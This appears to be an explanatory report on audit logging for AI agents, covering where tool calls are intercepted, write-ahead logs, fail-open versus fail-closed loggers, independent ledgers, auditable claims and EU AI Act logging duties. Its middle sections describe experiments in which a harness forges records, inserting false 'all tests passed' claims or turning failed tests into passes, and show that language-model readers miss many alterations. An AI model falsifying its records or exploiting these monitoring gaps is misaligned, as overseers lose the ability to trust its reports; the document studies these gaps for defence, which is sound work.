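Aegis raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, a rate that would mean about 12 false alarms a day for an agent making 1,000 harmless calls daily. It also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set. Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks, but it isn't fully independent of the agent's software because it relies on a library inside that software to extract each call. Its records identify the immediate executor and the session, but not the full chain back to the person who delegated the work.

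The position of the check affects both the delay and the contents of the record. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, compared four positions using Oathpost, a system that Shaw built:

| Position | What it sees of a call | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's own code | All the arguments and the tool's definition, but no network destination | 39.5 ms |
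| Hook that a coding agent runs before each call | The tool name and input, as the coding agent reports them | 43.9 ms |
| Proxy on the network path | The destination and the main fields of the request | 54.7 ms |
| Gateway in front of a tool server | The tool name and arguments | 91.8 ms |

These times come from one laptop and aren't directly comparable with the Aegis result. Whenever one of the other three positions could forward a test call, its decision and record matched the wrapper's, apart from one defect. In the last position, the caller's identity comes from the gateway's settings, so several agents behind one gateway could appear under the same name unless the company configures the gateway carefully.

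### Why record an action before it happens?

If the harness logs a database write only after the write has finished, a crash between the write and the log entry will leave version 19 in the database with no record of it in the log. If the harness logs the write only beforehand, the log may show a change that never took place. The company therefore needs one entry for the intention before the action and another for the outcome afterwards.

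Databases have long used a similar method, called write-ahead logging. The database describes each change in a log before making it, and after a crash it uses the log to finish or undo incomplete changes. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, adapt this to agents:

1. The model proposes an action, and the software adds it to a log as an intention.
2. One or more checkers read the intention and add their votes.
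3. Another component counts the votes and adds a decision to proceed or abort.
4. If the decision is to proceed, an executor carries out the action and adds the result.

The log is on a separate machine, and each component can add only the types of entry it is allowed to write. The company can therefore stop the executor, which runs code written by the model, from adding a vote for its own action.

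Recovery is harder for an agent than for a database, because a database log describes changes in a fixed form that the database can repeat or undo, whereas an agent may run any program. After a crash, LogAct has the agent read its log, examine its surroundings, work out how far the action got, and then try to finish the action or compensate for it. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that this can't guarantee a clean state. An auditor should treat the agent's conclusion about how far the action got as an inference, but the original intention in the log is still good evidence of what the agent was about to do.

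An entry with no outcome should be clearly marked. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) creates each entry as "incomplete" before the operation starts. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) labels a call interrupted by a crash "outcome unknown, check before repeating". That label is more accurate than recording a failure, but the harness also gives it to calls that had not started when it crashed. The harness passes each entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so the log survives if the harness crashes but may lose entries in a power cut.

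To settle an unknown outcome, the auditor has to check the affected service. *Nexus* (2026) tested this by stopping an agent after an outside database had saved a change but before the agent had recorded it. The agent's log couldn't show whether the change had happened, but the database rows could. *L3M* (2026) notes that an action and the record of its result remain separate operations, however carefully the harness keeps its log. If the purchasing agent sent a request number with each write and the supplier database saved it, an auditor could match the intention to version 19 even after a crash.

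Some details don't exist until the action is under way. If a command's input is available in advance, Tracekit Box records the input's hash with the decision to allow the command. If the input arrives while the command is running, Box can add the hash only to the closing entry, beside the command's exit status. In that case, an approval given beforehand can't have covered the input's exact contents.

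### What should happen when the logger fails?

If the logger stops working, the company can block the agent's actions until the logger is working again (failing closed), which interrupts work, or let them proceed (failing open), which leaves gaps in the record. *Tracekit Box* argues that unmarked gaps are the worst, because a lost entry then looks like an event that never happened.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests how well Oathpost avoids such gaps. Oathpost saves each decision in a hash chain before telling the agent's software whether a call may run. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error. The agent's software then either refuses the call or, if the company has chosen to fail open, runs it and saves a gap marker showing that the call ran without a decision. The software stores the marker on its own disk because the main log may be unavailable.

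Shaw sent 155,946 requests in 70 runs. In all but five runs, some part of the system crashed, froze, slowed down, lost its connection or ran out of space. Every decision that reached the agent's side was in the log exactly once.

Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before it was safely on disk. Crashes in five more runs lost the entries for seven decisions that Oathpost had already sent out. The lost entries were the newest, so every hash chain still passed its check.

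Because Oathpost fails closed, it typically refused between a fifth and a quarter of all requests in a 75-second run with a fault. Most of the faults lasted 20 seconds. Saving the record also limits speed, because each customer's entries go into one chain in order. In repeated tests, one customer could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second without long delays, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9. That is plenty for one purchasing agent but might not be enough for a company with thousands of busy agents. All the tests ran on one laptop and covered only accidental faults.

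A recorded decision also doesn't prove that the call ran. In 287 cases Oathpost saved a decision that never reached the agent's side, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after its client software's two-second deadline. A fail-closed client would have refused those calls, so an auditor who counted every "allow" as an action would have counted too many. In a separate test of fail-open calls, 65 had both a decision and a gap marker because the client stopped waiting before the decision arrived. The company needs to log outcomes too, and to give each call an identifier so nobody counts it twice.

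Oathpost fails open by default, and the defect in Shaw's comparison of positions shows why this can be risky. The coding agent's hook never requested a decision for five test calls with very large numbers in their arguments. When the session was set to fail closed, the hook refused these calls but left no decision record. When it was set to fail open, the hook didn't stop them, and the only sign was a higher count of missing records. An unusual call can therefore leave a gap in the record even when nothing has crashed.

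Other recorders deliberately fail open. According to Shaw, NovaFabric drops events when it can't reach its collector, so that recording never delays the agent. This is reasonable for a tool that helps developers find bugs, but it would be a poor choice for recording changes to bank details.

Tracekit Box varies its response according to what it would lose:

- If the service that signs its records stops answering, Box refuses every later action that needs a decision.
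- If it can't save an important observation, such as the agent's use of a password, it stops the virtual machine and records the gap.
- If it can't save the outcome of an action that has already finished, it counts the loss and lets the agent continue.

The last rule makes sense because stopping the agent wouldn't undo the action. The purchasing company could likewise fail closed for payments and changes of bank details, and fail open with a gap marker when the agent only looks up stock levels. It should also keep the basic record as simple as possible. *Observability for Delegated Execution* recommends that the time, tool, operation and outcome still reach the log if the software that adds further detail fails.

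### Can anyone check a record that the harness wrote?

Even a logger that never fails will save a false entry if the harness sends it one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether someone who wasn't present at a run can check the harness's record of it.

In one experiment, researchers added a hash chain to the records of aider, an open-source coding agent, and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, claiming that all the tests had passed. The harness's own hash chain verified on all 28 runs, because the harness calculated the hashes after the content had been falsified.

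Dai and colleagues then examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the framework itself wrote. A language model made these judgements and had to cite the relevant lines of code. A model from another company reached the same judgement on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that met the standard. Human reviewers checked some of the survey's other findings but not this one. The survey also excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

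*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a slightly better result. Of the projects it surveyed, 40% had no audit log and 5% had one designed to reveal tampering. The two results are compatible, because a log can reveal later tampering even if the harness supplies everything in it.

#### Tool calls missing from ordinary records

Dai and colleagues also found missing entries in software they hadn't modified. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model to send only one. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection.

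In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%), with gaps in 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls and 14 had an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of these calls, so the gaps probably didn't hide any changes to files, but they would still matter to an auditor who wanted to know what the model had tried to do. Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or labels in 33 of 365 unaltered records, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

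#### How well do readers notice changes?

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could notice that something was wrong with a record. They copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one message in each copy. They checked that a model shown both versions side by side couldn't reliably pick out the altered one. Three language models and a panel of people then judged each version without seeing the other.

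| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall, though it noticed only about half of the alterations. Gemini flagged more, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered records. The alterations were careful, so readers might do better with clumsy ones.

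The models were much better at working out what had gone wrong in the code. With the record, the code changes and the original test failure, they identified the fault in 74–91% of runs. But they overestimated the share of citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who uses a model to read logs shouldn't rely on it to judge which parts are trustworthy.

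#### Comparing two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues therefore had software outside the harness write an independent record, which they call a ledger. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, while another program logged process starts and file changes. In the GPT-5.5 runs, database permissions stopped the harness from adding entries in the outside software's name. In most earlier runs nothing prevented this, but no harness did it.

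Let $L$ be the set of messages in the ledger and $R$ the set in the harness's record. The software makes two comparisons:

$$\text{omitted} = L \setminus R, \qquad \text{added} = R \setminus L$$

The first finds messages that passed between the harness and the model but are missing from the harness's record. If the model had sent three tool calls and the record contained only one, the other two would appear here. The second finds messages in the record that never passed through the proxy, such as the invented sentence about the tests. It also finds reworded messages, because their new wording isn't in the ledger.

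The comparison needs rules for each harness. The software has to split each type of record into messages, which takes 15 to 26 lines of code. It also has to ignore text that the harness legitimately adds and text that it never sends to the model.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
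| The other two harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The middle row is the strongest evidence because Dai and colleagues committed to every rule before the records existed. In the first test, they added some exceptions after reading the records. With only the exceptions they had chosen beforehand, they would have wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. For the last row, they had to correct how their script read one harness's database.

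The zeros count false alarms about added or changed messages. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were the ones with tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different task, the software flagged every one, so the rules weren't simply too weak to flag anything. Adversarial tests revealed one gap in the rules, which the researchers closed, though the fix caused a few false alarms.

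The comparison has to be automatic to be useful. The models were no better at identifying the fault when they received the ledger along with the record. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether the ledger would help the models notice alterations.

A harness could also give the same false information to the model and the auditor. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the proxy's log contained the false result too. But the program that monitored processes had recorded the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code revealed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and caused no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. The company therefore needs evidence of what the agent did as well as of the messages between the agent and the harness.

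#### Storage and the provider's copies

The ledger adds little delay, a median of about 1 millisecond per model call. In the GPT-5.5 runs on the first three harnesses, it needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, including a copy of each record. It actually took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their entire record at every step and the ledger kept every version. The researchers estimate that storing only the changes would reduce this to 1.95 times.

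The ledger's operator could still rewrite it, and its hash chain, before giving it to an auditor. The model provider's stored copies offer some protection, since the operator can't edit them. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs within 24 hours. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and the comparisons gave the same results with either source.

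The provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls from the other two harnesses, which receive the model's replies piece by piece as it writes them. A provider's copy also covers only the messages to and from the model, so it wouldn't have exposed the false test result. The study retrieved copies from only one provider.

#### Limits of the study

The study used five harnesses and 14 coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. A purchasing agent that works for weeks and stores its own notes would produce much longer records, and the comparison might raise more false alarms on them. Most of the alterations were also single changes made by the researchers' script.

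The comparison also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes. The proxy can't confirm the last tool result of a run, because that result never goes back to the model. One of the two missed alterations changed "failed" to "passed" in a last tool result.

The results also assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. If the dishonest employee who arranged the new bank account also ran the ledger, the company would need the provider's copies or a checkpoint held by someone else.

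The ledger would have another gap for the supplier row, because its log of processes and files would record that the agent's machine had contacted the database, but not what the database had changed. The independent record of version 19 would have to come from the database's own history, so the people who run the agent shouldn't be able to edit that history.

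## What can an auditor conclude from the records, and what if some are missing?

Suppose the purchasing company tells its suppliers that a second person approves every change to bank details. An auditor has the agent's log, the approval log and the database's history of each row. Before comparing them, the auditor needs to know exactly what the company is claiming. "Every change" might include changes clerks made by hand, and the company may have used a different rule in January.

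### What makes a claim checkable?

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things in advance:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The company's claim that "our agent is safe" fails this test whatever the logs contain. It could pass if it read "every change that the purchasing agent made to a supplier's bank details from July to September met version 4 of the bank-details rule" and then listed the three logs, who or what writes each one, and a decision rule.

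Zhao and colleagues adapted this idea from professional auditing. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, an auditor checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting a job. Settling these points early also stops either side from choosing a convenient meaning of "approved" after reading the logs.

For a claim that every action met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

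- **Contradicted**: the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported**: there is evidence that the records include every action covered by the claim, and each of those actions met the policy.
- **Undecidable**: neither of these is true, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Nian and colleagues allowed for an undecidable result even when judging a single action. To support a claim about many actions, an auditor also needs evidence that no other actions took place.

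### One claim about emails in five states

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented example. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm says that "a person approves every external email". They rewrite this as a claim that, in March 2026, every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7.

Under P-7, the firm's authorisation server must hold a grant that names the email's recipient and contains the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it excludes emails without attachments and lets one approval cover several documents for the same recipient.

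The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries and calculates each attachment's hash.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding | Record that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration | March claim undecidable | None yet, because a configuration doesn't record any emails |
| B | Matching entries for email tx-19 in all three logs | This email met P-7 | The server's log, which contains an earlier grant |
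| C | A confirmation of tx-23 in the agent's chat window, and its delivery | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted | The server's complete log, which contains no grant |
| D | An entry for tx-31 with no grant, and a gap in the server's log | This email is undecidable | The lost part of the server's log |
| E | Four deliveries in the gateway's log, but three in the agent's | The fourth email is undecidable | A record of who or what sent it |

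In State A, the configuration lets the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. That is a finding about the agent's permissions, but it doesn't show what the agent sent in March.

The evidence in State B is good because the server logged a user called Alvarez approving the grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and hash. This settles tx-19, but the auditor would still have to check every other March email.

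In State C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after someone using Alvarez's account clicked to confirm it in the chat window. The agent's software recorded that click, but P-7 requires a grant from the server. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

The auditor finds no record of a grant in State D either, but the firm lost an hour of the server's log when it moved its storage. Someone may have approved the email during that hour, so it would be wrong to report a violation. The auditor can report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

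State C also depends on when the lost hour occurred. People can approve a grant well before the agent uses it, so if the hour came before tx-23, it might have contained the grant for that email too. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the server's log to be complete for the period in which someone could have issued the grant.

In State E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain but omits an email that the gateway delivered. The agent may have sent the email by another route, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's email account. The server has no grant for this email, so if the agent sent it, the email broke P-7. If the gateway recorded which program sends each email, auditors could settle such cases in future.

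### Why can't better analysis settle these cases?

Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants. Now imagine a second history in which it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of its log. The log would be the same in both histories. Take any decision rule that reads only this log and never gives a wrong verdict:

1. The rule must give the same verdict for both histories, because it reads the same log.
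2. "Supported" would be wrong for the history with three emails.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong for the history with two.
4. The rule must therefore return "undecidable".

The central proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* shows that if two histories leave the same records and a claim is true in only one of them, an auditor can't tell from those records whether the claim is true. A more experienced auditor or a more capable model couldn't tell either. The auditor needs another record that differs between the two histories, such as the gateway's log.

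Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, uses similar reasoning to show what happens when records disappear. Let $W(E)$ be all the possible runs that could have produced the evidence $E$. A violation is established if every run in $W(E)$ breaks the rule, ruled out if none does, and unknown otherwise. If someone loses part of the evidence and leaves $E'$, then

$$W(E) \subseteq W(E')$$

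because every run that fitted the full evidence also fits what remains. Losing records can therefore turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but can't reverse it.

This is true only if the auditor also stops treating the damaged records as complete. In State D, an auditor who still assumed the server's log was complete would wrongly report a violation.

### Three conditions for supporting a claim

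Zhao and colleagues use the two-histories argument to derive three conditions for supporting a claim. They assume that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their records but never invent any. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them.

**Coverage.** To conclude that no violation occurred, an auditor needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded one. Without it, the records would look the same if there had been a violation that the agent didn't log and no independent writer recorded, so they can't support the claim. A gateway that every external email must pass through would record any extra email, and the database's own history would record any extra change to the supplier rows.

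If the policy requires a person to approve an action's exact details, an independent record must show that someone approved them. The agent's own log is not enough, because it could look the same if nobody had approved the action. An independent record is also insufficient if it omits an important value. For example, an entry that reads "bank change approved" without an account number would fit approval of either the account in question or a different one.

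Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints protect only the entries that the agent logged, so they can't replace evidence that the log is complete. Zhao and colleagues make this point because companies offer signed logs as audit trails.

A claim can meet all three conditions and still lack support. For instance, if the agent can send email through a personal webmail account, even a perfect gateway log won't cover everything it sent.

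### Why is one exception enough?

Once the records establish that tx-23 broke P-7, the claim that no March email broke it is false, and further evidence about other emails can't change that. Supporting the claim is much harder than refuting it, because the auditor has to match every March delivery with a grant.

Suppose the purchasing agent made 400 changes to bank details in a quarter, and the auditor finds valid approvals for 399. If the company has lost the approval log for the other change, the claim that all 400 had approval is undecidable, but the auditor can still report the 399 results. Financial auditors often test a sample and ignore errors too small to matter. Zhao and colleagues leave out both practices, so calling a claim "supported" requires stricter proof than an ordinary audit opinion does. A company that wanted to claim 99% compliance would need a different decision rule.

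They apply the same approach to other common claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records that identify the model, tool definitions and controls, and match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers those controls |
| "Every external action is logged" | A comparison in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
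| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy in force, checked against complete records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | A checkpoint held by someone else, and a comparison with a record the agent doesn't write | Events that no second record covers, and whether tampering is impossible |

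### How realistic are the assumptions?

The assumption that an agent's software never invents entries is doubtful, since Dai and colleagues made a harness invent them. Without that assumption, the impossibility results would still hold, because allowing invented entries only increases the number of histories that could fit the records, but the finding on tx-23 would be weaker. The gateway's log identifies only the email account, which a person might also have used, so the evidence that the agent sent tx-23 comes from the agent's own log. If that entry might be false, tx-23 is as undecidable as the fourth email.

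Records written by an independent system can also be wrong. If the authorisation server had lost its record of a grant, an auditor would accuse the firm of a violation that never happened. A log can lose entries without any sign, as happened in Shaw's database crashes, so an auditor should ask how the company knows its approval log is complete before treating a missing approval as a violation.

Zhao and colleagues also assume that an approval from a signed-in account comes from its owner, which would be false if a colleague used Alvarez's unlocked computer. Three separate writers produce the logs, but all three belong to the same firm. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit's independence by the parties, the underlying systems and the evidence involved. If two agents on the same underlying system confirm each other, it counts them as one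 opinion.

Zhao and colleagues haven't tried their method on a real audit. They suggest a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records and sign the shortened logs again. The researchers would then count the correct verdicts, the correct "undecidable" answers and the false accusations, and measure how long each check took.

Han ran a similar test with language models as the auditors. The models had to decide from the records whether a team of agents had broken one of its internal rules, such as a rule against counting two copies of the same report as independent evidence. In some cases, Han removed decisive records, so the only correct answer was "unknown".

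With ordinary instructions, the model gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 such cases. It did so in 53 of 533 valid answers when the instructions explained what evidence each verdict required, and in 8 of 435 when they also included worked examples. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the model failed to return a valid answer in 22% of all cases with the explanation and 33% with the added examples. Han calls the result inconclusive.

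The improvement didn't fully carry over to another system either. Removing irrelevant records shouldn't change a verdict. With the fuller instructions, it never did in 287 pairs of cases from Han's own benchmark, but on records from a separately developed system, the verdict stayed the same in only 13 of 28 pairs. Companies that use a model to audit logs should give it explicit rules about missing evidence and test it on their own records.

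Han's results also show that an auditor can't infer compliance from a good outcome. When Han deliberately broke the team's rules for accepting and counting evidence, the team still reached the correct answer in 43 of 72 runs.

### What can an auditor recover when logs are missing?

When records are missing, an auditor should first look for other copies and traces. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) gave OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, a series of tasks and compared the computer's disk before and after each one. They found conversation transcripts with tool calls, old copies of the settings, memory files, and logs of scheduled tasks. If someone has deleted one of these, the others may still show what the agent did. But the agent's own software produces most of these files, so they aren't independent records of its actions.

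Missing detail makes it much harder to find the cause of a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested methods for identifying the agent and step responsible when a team of agents fails. Full traces improved accuracy by up to 76% over traces that contained only the agents' outputs. Even these full traces may not be enough for a verdict. Han checked 156 of them for violations of four kinds of internal rule and couldn't establish any. The records were inconclusive on every question in 147 cases, and in the other nine they only ruled out one narrow kind of failure.

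#### Estimating how many actions are missing

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, uses a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many actions are missing from every log. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log caught 48 of the 80 actions in the first, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all the actions, the total is

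$$\hat N = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100$$

The two logs contain 92 different actions between them, so about eight are missing from both.

Theodoro tested a version of this by replaying recorded agent sessions while stopping and restarting the software that forwards the logs. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had integrity problems, and if they count as failures, the success rate drops from 97% to just under the 90% target. The method depended on a record of the data's final state. Without it, the interval contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs.

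The estimate can fail without warning. In simulations, Theodoro raised the rate of loss by a fifth for actions that the final-state record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, down from about 95%, but was barely wider. This is worrying for fraud cases, because a dishonest employee would choose which entries to delete. Forged entries and scripts that contain many unlogged actions also cause errors.

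An estimate of how many actions are missing could cast doubt on the claim that a company logs everything, but even a good estimate couldn't show which actions were missing or whether anyone had approved them.

#### Tracing text back to the agent that wrote it

Sometimes only an agent's finished text survives, for instance because someone has pasted it into a report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to find out which agent in a team wrote each part. They call it implicit execution tracing, and it works like this:

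1. Each agent has its own secret key. As it writes, its software slightly changes the probabilities of different tokens (words or parts of words) in a pattern that depends on the key.
2. The auditor has a registry of the keys and measures how well each agent's pattern fits each stretch of about 64 tokens.
3. A statistical test looks for places where the best-fitting agent changes, and divides the text there.
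4. The auditor assigns each part to the agent whose pattern fits it best.

With teams of four to six agents, this method identified the author of 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens. The best method that didn't use hidden patterns got 72.9% to 76.6% right, and language models that only read the text got less than a third right.

Nian and colleagues also cite a much lower figure from this work, 21.51% to 24.45%, for "agent-level attribution" after the agents' names had been removed. This figure comes from a different and harder test, in which the researchers removed the names from transcripts of failed tasks and used the hidden patterns to restore them. A language model then had to name the agent that had caused the failure.

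| Transcript given to the model | How often it named the right agent |
|---|---|
| Names intact, with hidden patterns | 33.13–54.16% |
| Names removed, then restored from the patterns | 21.51–24.45% |
| Names removed, no patterns | 0–4.17% |

The ranges cover three ways of questioning the model. Tracing recovered about half of the model's performance with the names intact, which was itself not very good. After the names were restored, the model found the exact step that caused the failure at most 14.71% of the time.

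Nian and colleagues say that tracing can't replace good logs. It can't check whether an action complied with a policy or repair a record that someone has altered. If no surviving record contains the approver's name, analysing the text won't reveal it. An account number in version 19 of the supplier row would be far too short to trace, and the text wouldn't show which number it had replaced.

The company also has to prepare in advance. Every agent must use its key honestly, and the auditor needs the registry. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of its segments with text that had no pattern. Nian, Cao and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the patterns. The method could still be a useful backup for text that leaves a company's systems and may be separated from its logs.

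### Events, intent and legal liability

The records of tx-23 support a finding that the agent emailed a file to a press address without a grant. They don't show whether Alvarez wanted to send it, knew what it contained, or clicked out of habit. Even a valid grant wouldn't show what Alvarez understood.

Gruber and Hilgert describe the central question in such investigations as what the agent did "versus what the user requested, knew, or intended". The user's request may be in the log, but the auditor would need other evidence, such as interviews or messages to colleagues, to establish what the user knew or intended.

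Breaking P-7 is also different from breaking the law. An email could violate the firm's policy and be legal, or comply with it and still breach a duty of confidentiality. In the supplier case, an auditor might establish that the purchasing agent changed the account number and that no second person approved it. The law and the relevant contracts would determine whether the employee was negligent or whether the agent's vendor owes the company compensation.

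Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose limits on what investigators may conclude from different amounts of evidence:

| Evidence | Strongest permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| A plausible story based on the log | A hypothesis to investigate |
| A protected record, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | What the record contains |
| The above, plus replays that test whether an event led to the harm | What caused the harm |
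| The above, plus independent records from separate organisations | Which person or organisation to name |

On this scale, rerunning the purchasing agent with and without the email could support a claim that the email caused the new account number. Naming the employee would also require confirmation from outside the company. This caution is sensible, although Sardianos and colleagues have designed the system but haven't built or tested it.

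Even the cause can be hard to isolate when several agents work together. If three agents were each ready to make the same fraudulent change, removing any one of them from a replay wouldn't prevent it, so by that test none of them would be responsible. Sardianos and colleagues propose comparing the effect of removing all the agents with that of removing each one separately. They would report the figures as evidence and leave the verdict to others, partly because formal measures of responsibility don't reliably match people's judgements.

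They also suggest that a company publish, before its agent starts work, a signed list of the records it will keep and for how long. If an approval log were missing, an investigator could then tell whether the company had broken a promise to keep it or had never made one. The investigator might still be unable to tell whether the approval was given.

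## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

The law may require a company to keep an approval log even if the company never promised anyone it would. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires "high-risk" AI systems to produce logs. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts.

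Updating a supplier's address doesn't fall into either group, so the Act's logging duties probably wouldn't apply to the purchasing agent. They would apply if the company used a similar agent to rank job applicants.

### Who has to log what under the AI Act?

The duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

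| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires logs to make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. The logs must record events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Article 12 has no general list of events or fields to record.

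Remote biometric identification systems are the exception, and their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results. The reference database is part of the prior state, and the names of the verifiers are evidence of who accepted a match. But the log doesn't have to include inputs that produced no match, such as an image of someone the system failed to recognise.

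Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows the same wording for deployers. If rejected applicants could bring a discrimination claim a year later, the company would find it hard to defend deleting the hiring agent's logs after six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the records those rules already require.

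The phrase "under their control" matters when a vendor hosts the agent, because the vendor may hold the prompts and tool calls while the company holds only the agent's final messages. Each has to keep its own part, but Articles 19 and 26(6) don't require either to combine the two parts.

The retention duties are also limited to logs that the high-risk system generates automatically. The history of each row, which would be the best evidence of version 19, is generated by the database. Unless the database counts as part of the AI system, Article 26(6) doesn't seem to require the company to keep that history.

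### When do the duties begin?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for the products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to the regulation, delays in technical standards and in the national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems created the extra compliance burden that led to the changes.

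Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could sell a hiring agent in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 12, as long as it made no such change. Vendors often replace the models in their agents, so the exemption will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

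The regulation also gives the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, new powers over the systems it supervises directly. The office can inspect premises, copy records, and order a company to keep any data needed to check compliance. These powers could stop a company from deleting evidence during an investigation, but they can't recover the name of the person who approved a change if nobody recorded it.

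### Two draft standards on logging

Companies will mostly look to technical standards for the detail missing from Article 12. Following a standard is voluntary, but it can make compliance easier to prove. Once the Commission has reviewed a European standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this review happens after the standard is published, so the presumption doesn't apply straight away.

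Two logging standards are in development, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, which refers to it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. European publication was planned for May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970, about six months before the first deadline, with the Commission's review still to come.

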